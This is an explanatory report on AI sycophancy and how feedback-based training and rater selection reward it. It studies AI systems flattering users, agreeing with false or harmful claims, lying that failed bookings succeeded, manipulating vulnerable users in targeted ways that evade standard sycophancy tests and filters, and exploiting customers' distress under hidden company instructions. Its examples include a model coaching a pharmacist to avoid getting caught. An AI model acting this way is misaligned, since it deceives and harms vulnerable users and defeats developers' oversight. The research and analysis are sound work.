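People who know less about a subject may get worse advice because they give the chatbot worse input. Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) tested this in *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* with 60 people who had little experience of chatbots and an average age of 50. For each of four imaginary survival situations, participants ranked items by importance on their own, discussed the ranking with GPT-4o, then submitted a final ranking.

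The researchers compared each ranking with one made by experts, using a score that gives more weight to items near the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. The usual version of this score weights the item in position i by 1/log₂(i + 1), so second place counts 63% as much as first, and sixth place 36%. When a person's first ranking scored 0.1 higher, the chatbot's advice scored about 0.05 higher on average. For each wrong item in the first ranking, the advice had about 0.25 more wrong items on average.

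We would expect the same when people ask a model about their plans for a café. Someone who includes rent in the plan gets advice about it, while someone who forgets rent, and so needs that advice more, gets suggestions for the menu.

Another explanation is that some situations were harder than others for both people and GPT-4o. The researchers allowed for this when they analysed people's final rankings, but they don't mention doing so for the quality of the advice. The stronger evidence is that specific mistakes carried over from users' first rankings into the advice, and that advice containing more of the user's own mistakes was worse. The model may repeat these mistakes for reasons other than pleasing the user, though that leaves a person with a poor first ranking no better off. Koyuturk and colleagues suggest that a model may repeat items just because they are already in the conversation,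 which fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that models defer to claims in a prompt regardless of who makes them.

Halfway through, everyone watched a video about AI that warned of sycophancy. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts. The other learned to leave their own assumptions out of a prompt, ask for criticism and request evidence. Compared with the general tips, this training cut by 74% the odds that the chatbot would put a wrong item in exactly the position the user had given it. But it didn't reduce the share of wrong items that carried over or make people's final rankings more accurate. Because everyone saw the video, the experiment can't show whether its warning helped.

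A user's mood can also affect the answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained each of five models on 3,667 replies rewritten to sound warmer without changing their content. They asked the original and warm versions questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 8.6 points more often on the medical questions.

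The researchers also added a personal remark to each question. The gap between the warm and original versions grew to 11.9 points when the user said they were sad, and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Anger and happiness made no clear difference. In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

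To check that retraining itself wasn't the cause, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same replies. These models did about as well as the originals or better. Tone alone made no difference in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, but training a model to be warm can also change the content of its replies. Developers who want to keep a warm tone and drop the flattery therefore seem to need deliberate effort to do so.

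The experiment simulated sadness by adding a sentence to test questions, without involving people who were actually sad. The researchers acknowledge that people may rarely disclose something personal when asking a factual question. All five models date from 2024. The result is still worrying for companionship apps, which tend to offer warm characters and probably attract more than their share of unhappy people.

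Models may also treat users differently according to who they appear to be. In 2024, Elinor Poole-Dayan, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 multiple-choice questions with short biographies of the user attached. The models were less accurate when the biography described someone with little education or imperfect English, and accuracy fell most when the person had both traits. Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about 11% of questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native English speaker, compared with under 4% without a biography.

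Real users seldom introduce themselves with a biography, but a chatbot that stores earlier conversations may have much the same information about them. These models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may not behave this way. Developers could check by repeating the test on each new model, which would be cheap because it needs no human participants.

### When the same mistake costs more

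Flattering someone about their plan to open a café does more harm if they have children and no savings. The harm can be far greater for someone who is losing touch with reality or thinking of suicide. Most of what is known about these people comes from individual cases.

Chandra and colleagues cite 2025 press reports that the Human Line Project, a support group, had documented almost 300 cases of people developing delusions during long conversations with chatbots. Journalists had linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths, and families had filed five wrongful-death lawsuits. Eugene Torres, the accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, had no history of mental illness. According to *The New York Times*, he took more ketamine on the chatbot's advice and cut himself off from his family.

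The best-known suicide case is that of Adam Raine, who was 16. His parents sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had validated his suicidal thoughts and discussed methods with him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

If the transcripts survive, such cases can show what a chatbot wrote. Some replies are alarming whatever their effect, and a developer can decide without a controlled trial that its product shouldn't encourage anyone to take more ketamine. But a case can't show what would have happened without the chatbot. Torres was already taking ketamine, which can make the world seem unreal. Talking to a chatbot for hours every day may also be a symptom of developing psychosis, as well as a possible cause.

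Reported cases also can't show how common the problem is. A 2019 review led by the epidemiologist Hannah Jongsma estimated that about 27 in 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users in late 2025. At that rate, more than 200,000 of them would develop a psychotic disorder within a year even if chatbots had no effect, and many would have talked to ChatGPT about their delusions. Three hundred cases could therefore be coincidence, or they could be a tiny fraction of the true number, because most people who were harmed will never have heard of the Human Line Project.

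Reported cases also give a distorted picture of who is vulnerable, because journalists prefer people with surprising stories and complete transcripts. An accountant like Torres, with no history of mental illness, makes a more surprising story than someone with a long-standing diagnosis, so the Torres case doesn't show that such a history is irrelevant.

### How many users show signs of crisis

Developers can see far more conversations than journalists can. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in measurement could change the figures a lot.

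These are counts of people in distress, and the chatbot may not have harmed any of them. Some will have turned to it for help and benefited. To learn whether ChatGPT makes crises more common, researchers would need to know how often the same signs appear in similar people who don't use it.

The figures are more useful as a guide to how many people could suffer badly from a bad answer. Suppose that flattery did each of the 0.15% of users who show signs of suicidal intent a thousand times as much harm as it did anyone else. They would then suffer about 60% of all the harm. The factor of a thousand is invented, and nobody knows the true one. But because the possible harms range from an overrated poem to a death, counting the people flattery affects is a poor way to find out who suffers most of the harm.

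People in distress may also be worse off on the other two counts. If Ibrahim and colleagues' results apply to real conversations, someone who sounds sad gets less accurate answers from a warm chatbot. Someone with no one else to talk to is less likely to hear a second opinion before acting on the chatbot's answer.

### Why better evidence is hard to get

No ethics committee should approve the most direct experiment, which would assign people with depression or a history of psychosis to a flattering chatbot or a frank one and see who got worse. Akbulut and colleagues write that inducing real harm in experiments on people is not defensible, citing the Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles behind American research ethics. They used invented investment funds and supplements, put only small bonuses at stake, and left studying the exploitation of vulnerable groups to future work.

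The Belmont Report calls for extra protection for people who are less able to decide for themselves, and American rules generally require a parent's permission for research on children. Consent is a particular problem in studies of flattery because telling people beforehand that the chatbot will flatter them changes how they see it, so researchers usually explain afterwards. Most adults can be expected to accept the explanation, but if a chatbot has told someone for a week that they have uncovered a conspiracy, they may believe that the researchers are part of it.

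These rules also disadvantage the people they protect. Researchers test chatbots on healthy adults, but teenagers and psychiatric patients then use the same chatbots at home with no researcher watching. The Belmont Report's principles also include distributing the benefits of research fairly, and a group that never takes part in studies gets few of them.

Some useful experiments would expose nobody to extra risk. A developer could give a random group of existing users a less flattering version than the current one, and compare how often signs of crisis appeared in each group. If 0.07% of users normally show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, detecting a fall of one fifth would take about 500,000 people in each group. No university could recruit that many, but the two groups together would be little more than one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users. The developer would have to check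 that the less flattering version hadn't just made people stop confiding in it, since that would also reduce the signs.

OpenAI has accidentally run something close to this experiment. Its sycophantic update to GPT-4o moved millions of people to a more flattering model, then back again within days. Comparing signs of crisis in users' conversations before, during and after the update would give weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and a few days may be too short for a delusion to develop. But the conversations have already taken place, so studying them, with proper privacy protection, would not expose anyone to more flattery.

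## Whose approval reaches training and release decisions?

In April 2025, OpenAI's test scores, user ratings and staff impressions of a new version of GPT-4o conflicted. The company's response is the clearest public example of whose approval counts when a developer decides whether to release a model.

### How the flattering GPT-4o got out

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. For each, its researchers tested many small changes separately and then combined them. The April update changed how the model used feedback, memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. One was the reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

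Users' approval may have been shaping ChatGPT for some time before it caused visible trouble. In its earlier, shorter statement about the episode, OpenAI described thumbs ratings as a normal part of how it teaches its models, and in the longer one it called the new signal "additional". Willison, by contrast, was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be training on the ratings for the first time after collecting them for a couple of years.

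The new version did well on most of OpenAI's fixed tests, but none of the tests the company used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. The safety tests that could block a launch mainly covered harm done by malicious users. In the A/B test, users seemed to like the new version.

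The expert testers were OpenAI's own model designers, who knew its written rules for model behaviour well. Those rules discourage sycophancy, but the testers reported only a change in tone or a vague sense that something was off, and OpenAI went ahead with the launch.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong, and Sam Altman publicly called the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying". That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

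The episode best fits the view that the majority likes flattery, because approval from ordinary users outweighed the doubts of specialists. But it also fits the literacy view's claim that knowledgeable people make flattery look like a matter of taste, since some testers treated it as a problem of style. Their unease would have had more influence if they could have said what was wrong.

Users also caught within a weekend what the A/B test had missed. Perhaps the people who complained were unlike the people in the test, or perhaps the same person enjoys flattery at first and tires of it within days. In its shorter statement, OpenAI blames too much attention to "short-term feedback" and promises to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, which fits the second explanation better. The company could check by comparing the ratings that the same users gave on their first and fourth days with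 the new version. If the ratings fell, a longer A/B test would have caught the problem without any experts.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

Less than four months later, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of test prompts written to provoke them, compared with 14.5% for GPT-4o. Many users found the new model cold. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users. It soon made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" and said its internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

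The protesters wanted the ordinary GPT-4o, not the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April, and they missed more than its flattery. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* covers 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other tasks. They came from only 381 accounts, an average of nearly four posts each, when ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users.

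These few hundred accounts were only part of the protest, but the feedback OpenAI acted on also came from a minority. OpenAI's (2026) announcement of GPT-4o's retirement says the company had restored the model after hearing from "a subset of Plus and Pro users", who pay for ChatGPT. They wanted more time to move their projects and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. OpenAI says their feedback directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which came with settings for warmth and enthusiasm. A fairly small group of committed customers therefore influenced models that other people used too.

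Users' influence had limits. According to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed in September 2025 that the service could override a user's choice of model when a conversation became sensitive or emotional. OpenAI then retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Users revolted again, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Fortune* attributed partly to the newer model's colder personality, but this time the company went ahead.

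OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates the demand, because by then only paying customers could choose it. If one user in twenty paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. The figure also doesn't measure how many free users would have chosen GPT-4o if they could.

Supporters campaigning to save GPT-4o were still posting in October 2026, eight months after its retirement, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese technology report. One proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that others could run it.

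Some of this loyalty may have little to do with warmth. Blake (2026), in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*, describes similar distress in November 2026, when fans of GPT-5.6 called its replacement inferior. People who have spent months learning how a model behaves lose something when it is retired, even if the new one is better by most measures.

Vocal users pushed OpenAI in opposite directions in the same year. In April, people irritated by flattery helped get an update withdrawn, and in August, people who missed GPT-4o helped bring back a model that flattered more than its successor. Both groups probably used ChatGPT a lot and knew it well. Frequent use makes people more likely to have strong opinions about a chatbot, but it doesn't determine what those opinions are.

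### Who annotates, rates and votes

The most detailed public description of OpenAI's annotators dates from 2022, when Long Ouyang and colleagues published a survey of the contractors whose comparisons had trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Of about 40 contractors, 19 replied. About three-quarters of the respondents were under 35 and nine in ten had a degree, and the most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi. OpenAI had chosen the contractors partly for how closely their judgements matched those of its researchers. It told them to put helpfulness to the user first when they labelled training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first when they judged the finished model.

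Anthropic took a looser approach in the same year, letting crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" meant when they made the comparisons in a collection known as HH-RLHF. Yuntao Bai and colleagues found that the crowdworkers agreed with the company's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A model trained on the researchers' choices could have turned out quite differently.

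Developers have since hired many specialists to judge answers in their own fields, so these surveys don't describe today's annotators. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer" (2026)* reports an experiment with 600 American adults recruited through Prolific, which gives a hint about who does paid online tasks. About 39% of participants rated their own AI expertise as advanced and 37% as intermediate, and nearly three-quarters used AI tools at least a few times a week. They were taking part in academic research, not training a commercial model, but if companies recruit from similar pools, complete beginners will be scarce among their annotators too.

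Annotators may also share biases unrelated to their backgrounds. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that shared working conditions can bias many of them in the same direction. For example, annotators at the end of a long shift might all prefer the more soothing of two answers. Companies often check quality by looking for annotators who disagree with the rest, but this would miss the bias because the tired annotators would agree with one another.

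OpenAI's two statements about the April update don't give the share of users who click the thumbs buttons or describe those who do. This matters because a minority who like an answer can outvote the majority if they are more likely to click. Suppose that 2,000 of 10,000 users love a flattering answer and 5% of them press thumbs-up, while the other 8,000 find it mildly annoying and 1% of them press thumbs-down. The answer gets 100 thumbs-up and 80 thumbs-down, an approval rate of 56%, although 80% of users disliked it.

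Some vulnerable users do rate answers. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. An automated classifier found signs of vulnerability, such as isolation or a mental health crisis, increasingly often during that period. The researchers could not tell whether more vulnerable people had begun to leave ratings or users had become more willing to mention their troubles. As models make fewer simple mistakes, people may also have fewer other reasons to rate them, so emotional conversations would make up more of the feedback.

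Visitors to public comparison sites are probably more expert. On Chatbot Arena, visitors enter a prompt and vote for one of two answers from unnamed models. Wei-Lin Chiang and colleagues, who created the site, wrote in 2024 that they expected its users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers. The votes matter because developers advertise their models' rankings and may adjust the models to rank higher. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The version Meta released to the public ranked 32nd. This suggests that even voters who know a lot about AI may be strongly influenced by a model's manner.

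In some training, one language model grades another's answers against a rubric, a written list of what to reward. No person compares the answers, so the judgement that counts is that of whoever wrote the rubric. To test the effect of such rubrics, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Meta, searched for 20 values that were especially likely to make a model judge favour sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, they report that these included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with rubrics that either emphasised or played down such a value.

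After 1,000 training steps, models trained on rubrics emphasising the chosen values agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than the others. The effect was modest, even though the values were picked to produce it, and values picked at random had effects in both directions. Still, a developer could make a model slightly more flattering by asking for empathy, without any feedback from users.

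### Do people approve of agreement or of flattery?

In 2023, Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues traced sycophancy to human preferences, partly by analysing about 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's HH-RLHF collection. Whether an answer matched the user's views was one of the best predictors of whether annotators chose it. This evidence is incomplete because users are often right, and an annotator who prefers the answer that agrees with a correct user is doing the job properly.

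Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to address this problem. They had a language model judge whether each user's claim deserved agreement and then grade how far each answer endorsed it. The model's judgements matched those of human readers about 92% of the time. They applied the model to comparisons from Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment. For Community Alignment, annotators in five countries chose among four answers. In the table, the gap is the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

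| | Chatbot Arena visitors | HH-RLHF crowdworkers | Community Alignment annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred the more agreeable answer | 28.4% | 35.5% | 15.8% |
| Answers equally agreeable | 51.8% | 39.6% | 69.8% |
| Preferred the less agreeable answer | 19.8% | 24.9% | 14.3% |
| Gap, all claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

The more agreeable of two answers won about 59% of the time on Chatbot Arena and in HH-RLHF, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. Much of this preference was for agreement with claims that deserved it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that it is too broad to say that annotators generally like flattery and models learn it from them.

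The bottom row is more troubling, particularly for anyone who hopes sophisticated users will reject flattery. Chatbot Arena's voters are probably the most knowledgeable of the three groups, yet they showed by far the strongest preference for agreement when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Their preference for agreement also rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points as the stakes of the claim went from low to high, while among Anthropic's crowdworkers it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

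The figure of 23.4 points is imprecise. The researchers reported only comparisons with more than 100 examples, and the margin of error with 100 would be about 13 points. The voters also judged replies to their own prompts, which John Schulman thinks encourages sycophancy, so having written the prompts could matter more than what they know. The three groups saw different questions and answers, so researchers would have to show all of them the same pairs to find out whether the groups really differ.

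### What else a high rating can reflect

In their experiments, Naveed and Fain avoided part of this problem by randomly assigning people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: ordinary, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic, and an "objective" version that was more accurate but that people liked less. They had 200 people discuss three policies, such as a four-day working week. On five-point scales, the objective version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary version. For respect, the objective version averaged 3.66, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version.

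These people were discussing matters of opinion, so they weren't rejecting correct facts. The objective version was more willing to disagree with them. They ended up less confident in their opinion in 13.9% of discussions with it, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary version. Some may have disliked losing an argument, and others the way the model argued. The experiment can't separate the two, because the instructions changed both.

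The users' preference did not clearly harm them either. Another 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 for the mildly sycophantic one, but the final emails were about equally good. These results therefore don't show that the least popular version is the best for users. However, the emails were simple complaints about headphones and noisy neighbours, which many people can write without much help.

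People also prefer sycophancy when they can compare it with alternatives. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose which they would most like to keep talking to. They chose the sycophantic one 54.6% of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

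Users may give a thumbs-up because the advice was good or because the response was pleasant, and a developer who treats both as signs of quality will reward pleasantness. Rehani and colleagues divide perceived sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. A user who enjoyed a chatbot's excitement may not have wanted it to agree with everything, but a thumbs-up doesn't record that difference.

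### Approval before and after regret

Outside experiments, the best evidence of what people approve of comes from Anthropic's study of Claude's users. The study concerns disempowerment, which its researchers define as leaving someone with false beliefs, value judgements that aren't really their own, or actions that go against their values. This overlaps with sycophancy but isn't the same. Claude might disempower a user by telling them that an imagined conspiracy against them is real, which is sycophantic, or by writing every message in their courtship, which isn't necessarily sycophantic.

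Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment than they did on average across all rated conversations. This was true for each of the three kinds of disempowerment. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe risk, that of distorting a user's view of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

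The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. When users appeared to have adopted a false belief, they still approved more often than average. When they appeared to have made a judgement or taken an action that wasn't true to themselves, they approved much less often. Many of these users had expressed regret in the conversation. Some, for example, had sent messages Claude drafted and then came back to say "it wasn't me".

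This difference suggests that ratings reflect a harm if the user has discovered it before rating the response. A user may regret sending a message within hours, but may never realise that a conspiracy theory they have come to believe is false. The café planner would have given a thumbs-up the evening before resigning, and nobody would have asked for another rating when the rent was due.

Another possible reason for the approval is that people who ask a chatbot to take over a decision like that it did what they asked. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The ratings were for whole conversations, so we can't tell from them which reply a user liked. But the pattern held across different subjects, so more generous ratings from people who discuss relationships can't be the whole explanation.

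Ratings like these don't necessarily determine what a model learns. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, Anthropic's term for a reward model, that the company had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts likely to draw out disempowering replies and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times. The preference model then picked the best answer from increasingly large batches. If it had favoured disempowering answers as the users did, it would have chosen them more often as the batches grew, but the rate hardly changed. The preference model did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers overall, and it sometimes chose one when a better answer was available.

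### Which way the feedback leans

The evidence suggests that the judgements used at different stages are skewed in different ways, and it is stronger for a skew towards flattery than for one towards sophisticated users. Insiders do the hands-on testing, but in April 2025 the A/B test outweighed their doubts. Users gave Claude more favourable thumbs ratings in conversations that put them at risk. Paid annotators had a weaker and less consistent preference for agreement, which varied with the group and probably with its instructions. After a release, people who care enough to protest can push a company towards or away from flattery.

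Sophisticated users are plausibly overrepresented at several of these stages, but most of the data on ratings and votes include no measure of what people know about AI. The limited evidence gives no reason to expect knowledgeable users to offset those swayed by flattery, because they may be the same people. Chatbot Arena's hobbyists and researchers favoured responses that agreed with users who were wrong. Naveed and Fain recruited through Prolific, where many participants use AI often, and the people they recruited still preferred the less candid versions. Feedback to developers could therefore reward flattery even if it came mostly from experienced users.

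Feedback sources also differ in timing. Annotators and Arena visitors judge an answer as soon as they read it, and most users who press a thumbs button probably do so soon afterwards. People who complain publicly are unrepresentative, but they can complain weeks later, when they know how following the advice has harmed them.

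## How training on ratings can miss or target a vulnerable minority

Ratings can miss a harm because the people who suffer it seldom rate answers, or because they rate answers without noticing the harm. A developer can correct the first error by collecting ratings from more of those people, but this does little about the second error, which can be larger.

### Who rates and what they notice

Suppose a chatbot's users fall into groups, such as people with friends to consult and people with nobody else to ask. The harm the chatbot does and the harm its raters report are:

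true harm = Σ (share of users × harm rate)

reported harm = Σ (share of raters × harm rate × chance of noticing)

Σ means the sum over the groups, and the harm rate is the chance that a conversation harms someone in the group. The second formula assumes that people report every harm they notice and never report one that didn't happen.

In this invented example, isolated users are the vulnerable group:

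| | Ordinary users | Isolated users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 90% | 10% |
| Share of raters | 98% | 2% |
| Conversations that harm them | 1% | 10% |
| Harms they notice | 60% | 20% |

True harm is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9% of conversations. Reported harm is 0.98 × 1% × 0.6 + 0.02 × 10% × 0.2, or about 0.63%. Isolated users suffer more than half of the true harm but account for 6% of the reports. A developer who read the reports would therefore conclude that the chatbot had a small problem, mostly with ordinary users.

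Recruiting raters who match the population raises reported harm only to 0.74%, because isolated users still don't notice most of the harm done to them. If the original, unrepresentative raters noticed every harm, the figure would be 1.18%. In this example, helping raters notice harm would do more than sampling them better, but the developer would need both to reach the true figure.

Undercounting harm can also lead a developer to release the more harmful of two versions. Suppose a new version halves the harm rate for ordinary users, to 0.5%, and doubles it for isolated users, to 20%. True harm rises from 1.9% to 2.45%, but reported harm falls from 0.63% to 0.37% with the original raters, and from 0.74% to 0.67% even with perfectly representative ones.

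Survey researchers routinely correct an unrepresentative sample by giving more weight to underrepresented groups. This method can't correct for harm that people didn't notice, because their ratings don't reflect it. To estimate how much harm people miss, a developer needs some other measure of what happened to them.

### When flattery pays only with a few users

So far the ratings have only failed to reveal a harm. Training on them can also create one. Suppose that 2% of users are vulnerable because they are insecure and rely on the chatbot for approval. On a scale from 0 to 1, everyone gives honest replies an average rating of 0.6. Flattery lowers this to 0.5 among ordinary users and raises it to 0.95 among insecure ones. The overall average changes as follows:

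flattering everyone: 0.98 × (−0.10) + 0.02 × 0.35 = −0.091

flattering only insecure users: 0.02 × 0.35 = +0.007

Training on these ratings discourages a model from flattering everyone but rewards it for flattering only the 2%, if it can identify them. The reward is tiny, but nothing offsets it, because the other 98% get the same replies as before and have no reason to lower their ratings.

Flattery can raise the expected rating even when the model is uncertain whether a user is insecure. If the chance that the user is insecure is p, this happens when 0.35p is greater than 0.10(1 − p), or when p is above about 22%. Only 2% of users are insecure, so reaching that threshold takes evidence that is about 14 times as common among them as among other users. Three separate clues, each two and a half times as common among insecure users, would be enough. For example, someone might apologise for asking,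 mention that nobody else listens and ask for reassurance, all in one message.

### The 2024 experiment

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed that training could produce this kind of targeting. The experiment is now part of the history of the subject, because its main model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was small even then. Language models also played the users, in four settings:

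- In therapy talk, users described a problem such as gambling or drinking and wanted someone to tell them to carry on.
- In action advice, users were wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time.
- In booking assistance, users asked for a ticket or a table, but the booking tool failed and they couldn't see that it had.
- In political questions, users let their own opinions show.

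In each round of training, the model held 160 conversations in a setting, and a simulated user rated each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the ten best-rated conversations as thumbs-up and the ten worst-rated as thumbs-down, then trained the model to write more like the best ten and less like the worst ten.

When every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds, despite its earlier safety training. It told people that failed bookings had succeeded and agreed with extreme political opinions. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist wanted to sell the pharmacy's medicine to pay for lottery tickets. The model called the plan clever and explained how to avoid getting caught.

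Williams and colleagues then tested a mix of therapy users, most of them sensible. Each conversation began with notes about the user, like those a chatbot with a memory might keep. The notes described vulnerable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and other users as independent. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

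The way the researchers selected conversations may have helped the model learn so easily. With 2% of users vulnerable, about three of every 160 conversations would involve one of them. If those three were among the ten best rated, 2% of users would supply nearly a third of the good examples. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from real users could have a similar effect if people mostly click when they feel strongly.

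In further tests, the researchers changed the clues available to the model. Without the notes, it learned from the wording of users' messages, and learned faster than before. When the wording was harder to distinguish, it did poorly after a single message but succeeded after two exchanges. When both kinds of user opened with identical messages, it could tell them apart only through further conversation, and its replies were harmful in 75% of conversations with vulnerable users and 20% with the others. It also learned quickly when the only difference was that vulnerable users liked red and the rest liked blue.

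The colour test shows that a model can target vulnerable people without representing them as vulnerable, by relying on any detail that goes with generous ratings. But half of the users in these further tests were vulnerable. When the group is rarer, the evidence that a user belongs to it has to be stronger before flattery raises the expected rating, so the results don't show that the model could have picked out 2% of users from subtle clues.

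### Why tests and remedies failed

The researchers gave the trained models two standard sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. One sycophancy test adds the user's guess to a quiz question, and the other asks for feedback on a poem or argument that the user claims to like or to have written. Scores often hardly changed, even for models trained entirely on vulnerable users, and the scores of the model trained with 2% vulnerable users were no different from the original model's. A quiz question gives no sign that the user is gullible, so it doesn't prompt the behaviour.

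Reading ordinary conversations isn't a reliable check either. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 50 conversations at random has a 36% chance of seeing none from a vulnerable user. A tester who chats to the model as themselves may never see the behaviour, however many conversations they have.

Williams and colleagues also asked the model to write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, so anyone looking for openly malicious reasoning would have found little. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reaches an answer, so this result is harder to interpret.

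The first remedy was to mix examples of safe behaviour into the training data. This barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations, even when such examples made up three-quarters of the data. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

The second was to have GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions of this filter, which often helped, but none was consistently the best. In booking assistance, filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to talk people out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter's input showed that the tool had failed, and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. It still missed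 conversations that used the subtler tactic, and the model learned from them.

### Later experiments and newer models

Using a larger model does not reliably prevent this kind of exploitation. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on three of the same settings, this time with half of the users vulnerable. Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy talk (a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation), but more in action advice (+0.81) and political questions (+0.72).

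Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to differences between the settings. In therapy talk, the model played a therapist and was told explicitly in its notes that some users were easily influenced. In the other two, it had to infer from users' writing whether they wanted validation or had fixed opinions. A larger model may be better both at recognising that it shouldn't exploit someone labelled as vulnerable and at working out what someone without a label, like most real users, wants to hear.

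The training method may also have limited the harm. It compared five of the model's replies to the same message, so it could reward a harmful reply only if the model had produced one. Some larger models earned high ratings safely, which shows that these users could be pleased without being harmed. Most safety tests given before training did not predict which models would become harmful. In action advice, however, models that did better on sycophancy tests before training exploited users less after it. A sycophancy test may therefore be more useful for choosing a model to train than for checking it afterwards.

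All 11 models date from 2024 or earlier. Evidence from current models comes from a different kind of experiment. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 15 models, including GPT-6.1-sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash, advise a company's customers, with hidden instructions from the company to steer them towards an option the model wouldn't normally recommend. One airline customer, for example, said money was extremely tight and asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. A model that had always recommended the refund now suggested the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now".

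Fourteen of the 15 models pushed the company's option, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. Among the nine open models, the instruction raised this kind of exploitation by 10.4 percentage points more for customers who said money was tight than for those who said it wasn't an issue. The increase was 6.7 points larger for anxious customers than for calm ones. The models did not single out people who said they knew little about the subject. GPT-6.1-sol pushed the company's option in at most 2.1% of replies.

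These models were following instructions, so the results show that many current models can turn a customer's weakness into a sales argument when their instructions give them a reason to. They don't show that training on approval would have the same effect. The results also cast doubt on filtering out exploitative replies. Jiang and colleagues found that general-purpose models acting as judges identified such replies with at most 62% accuracy on average, where guessing would score 50%. Specially trained detectors reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training.

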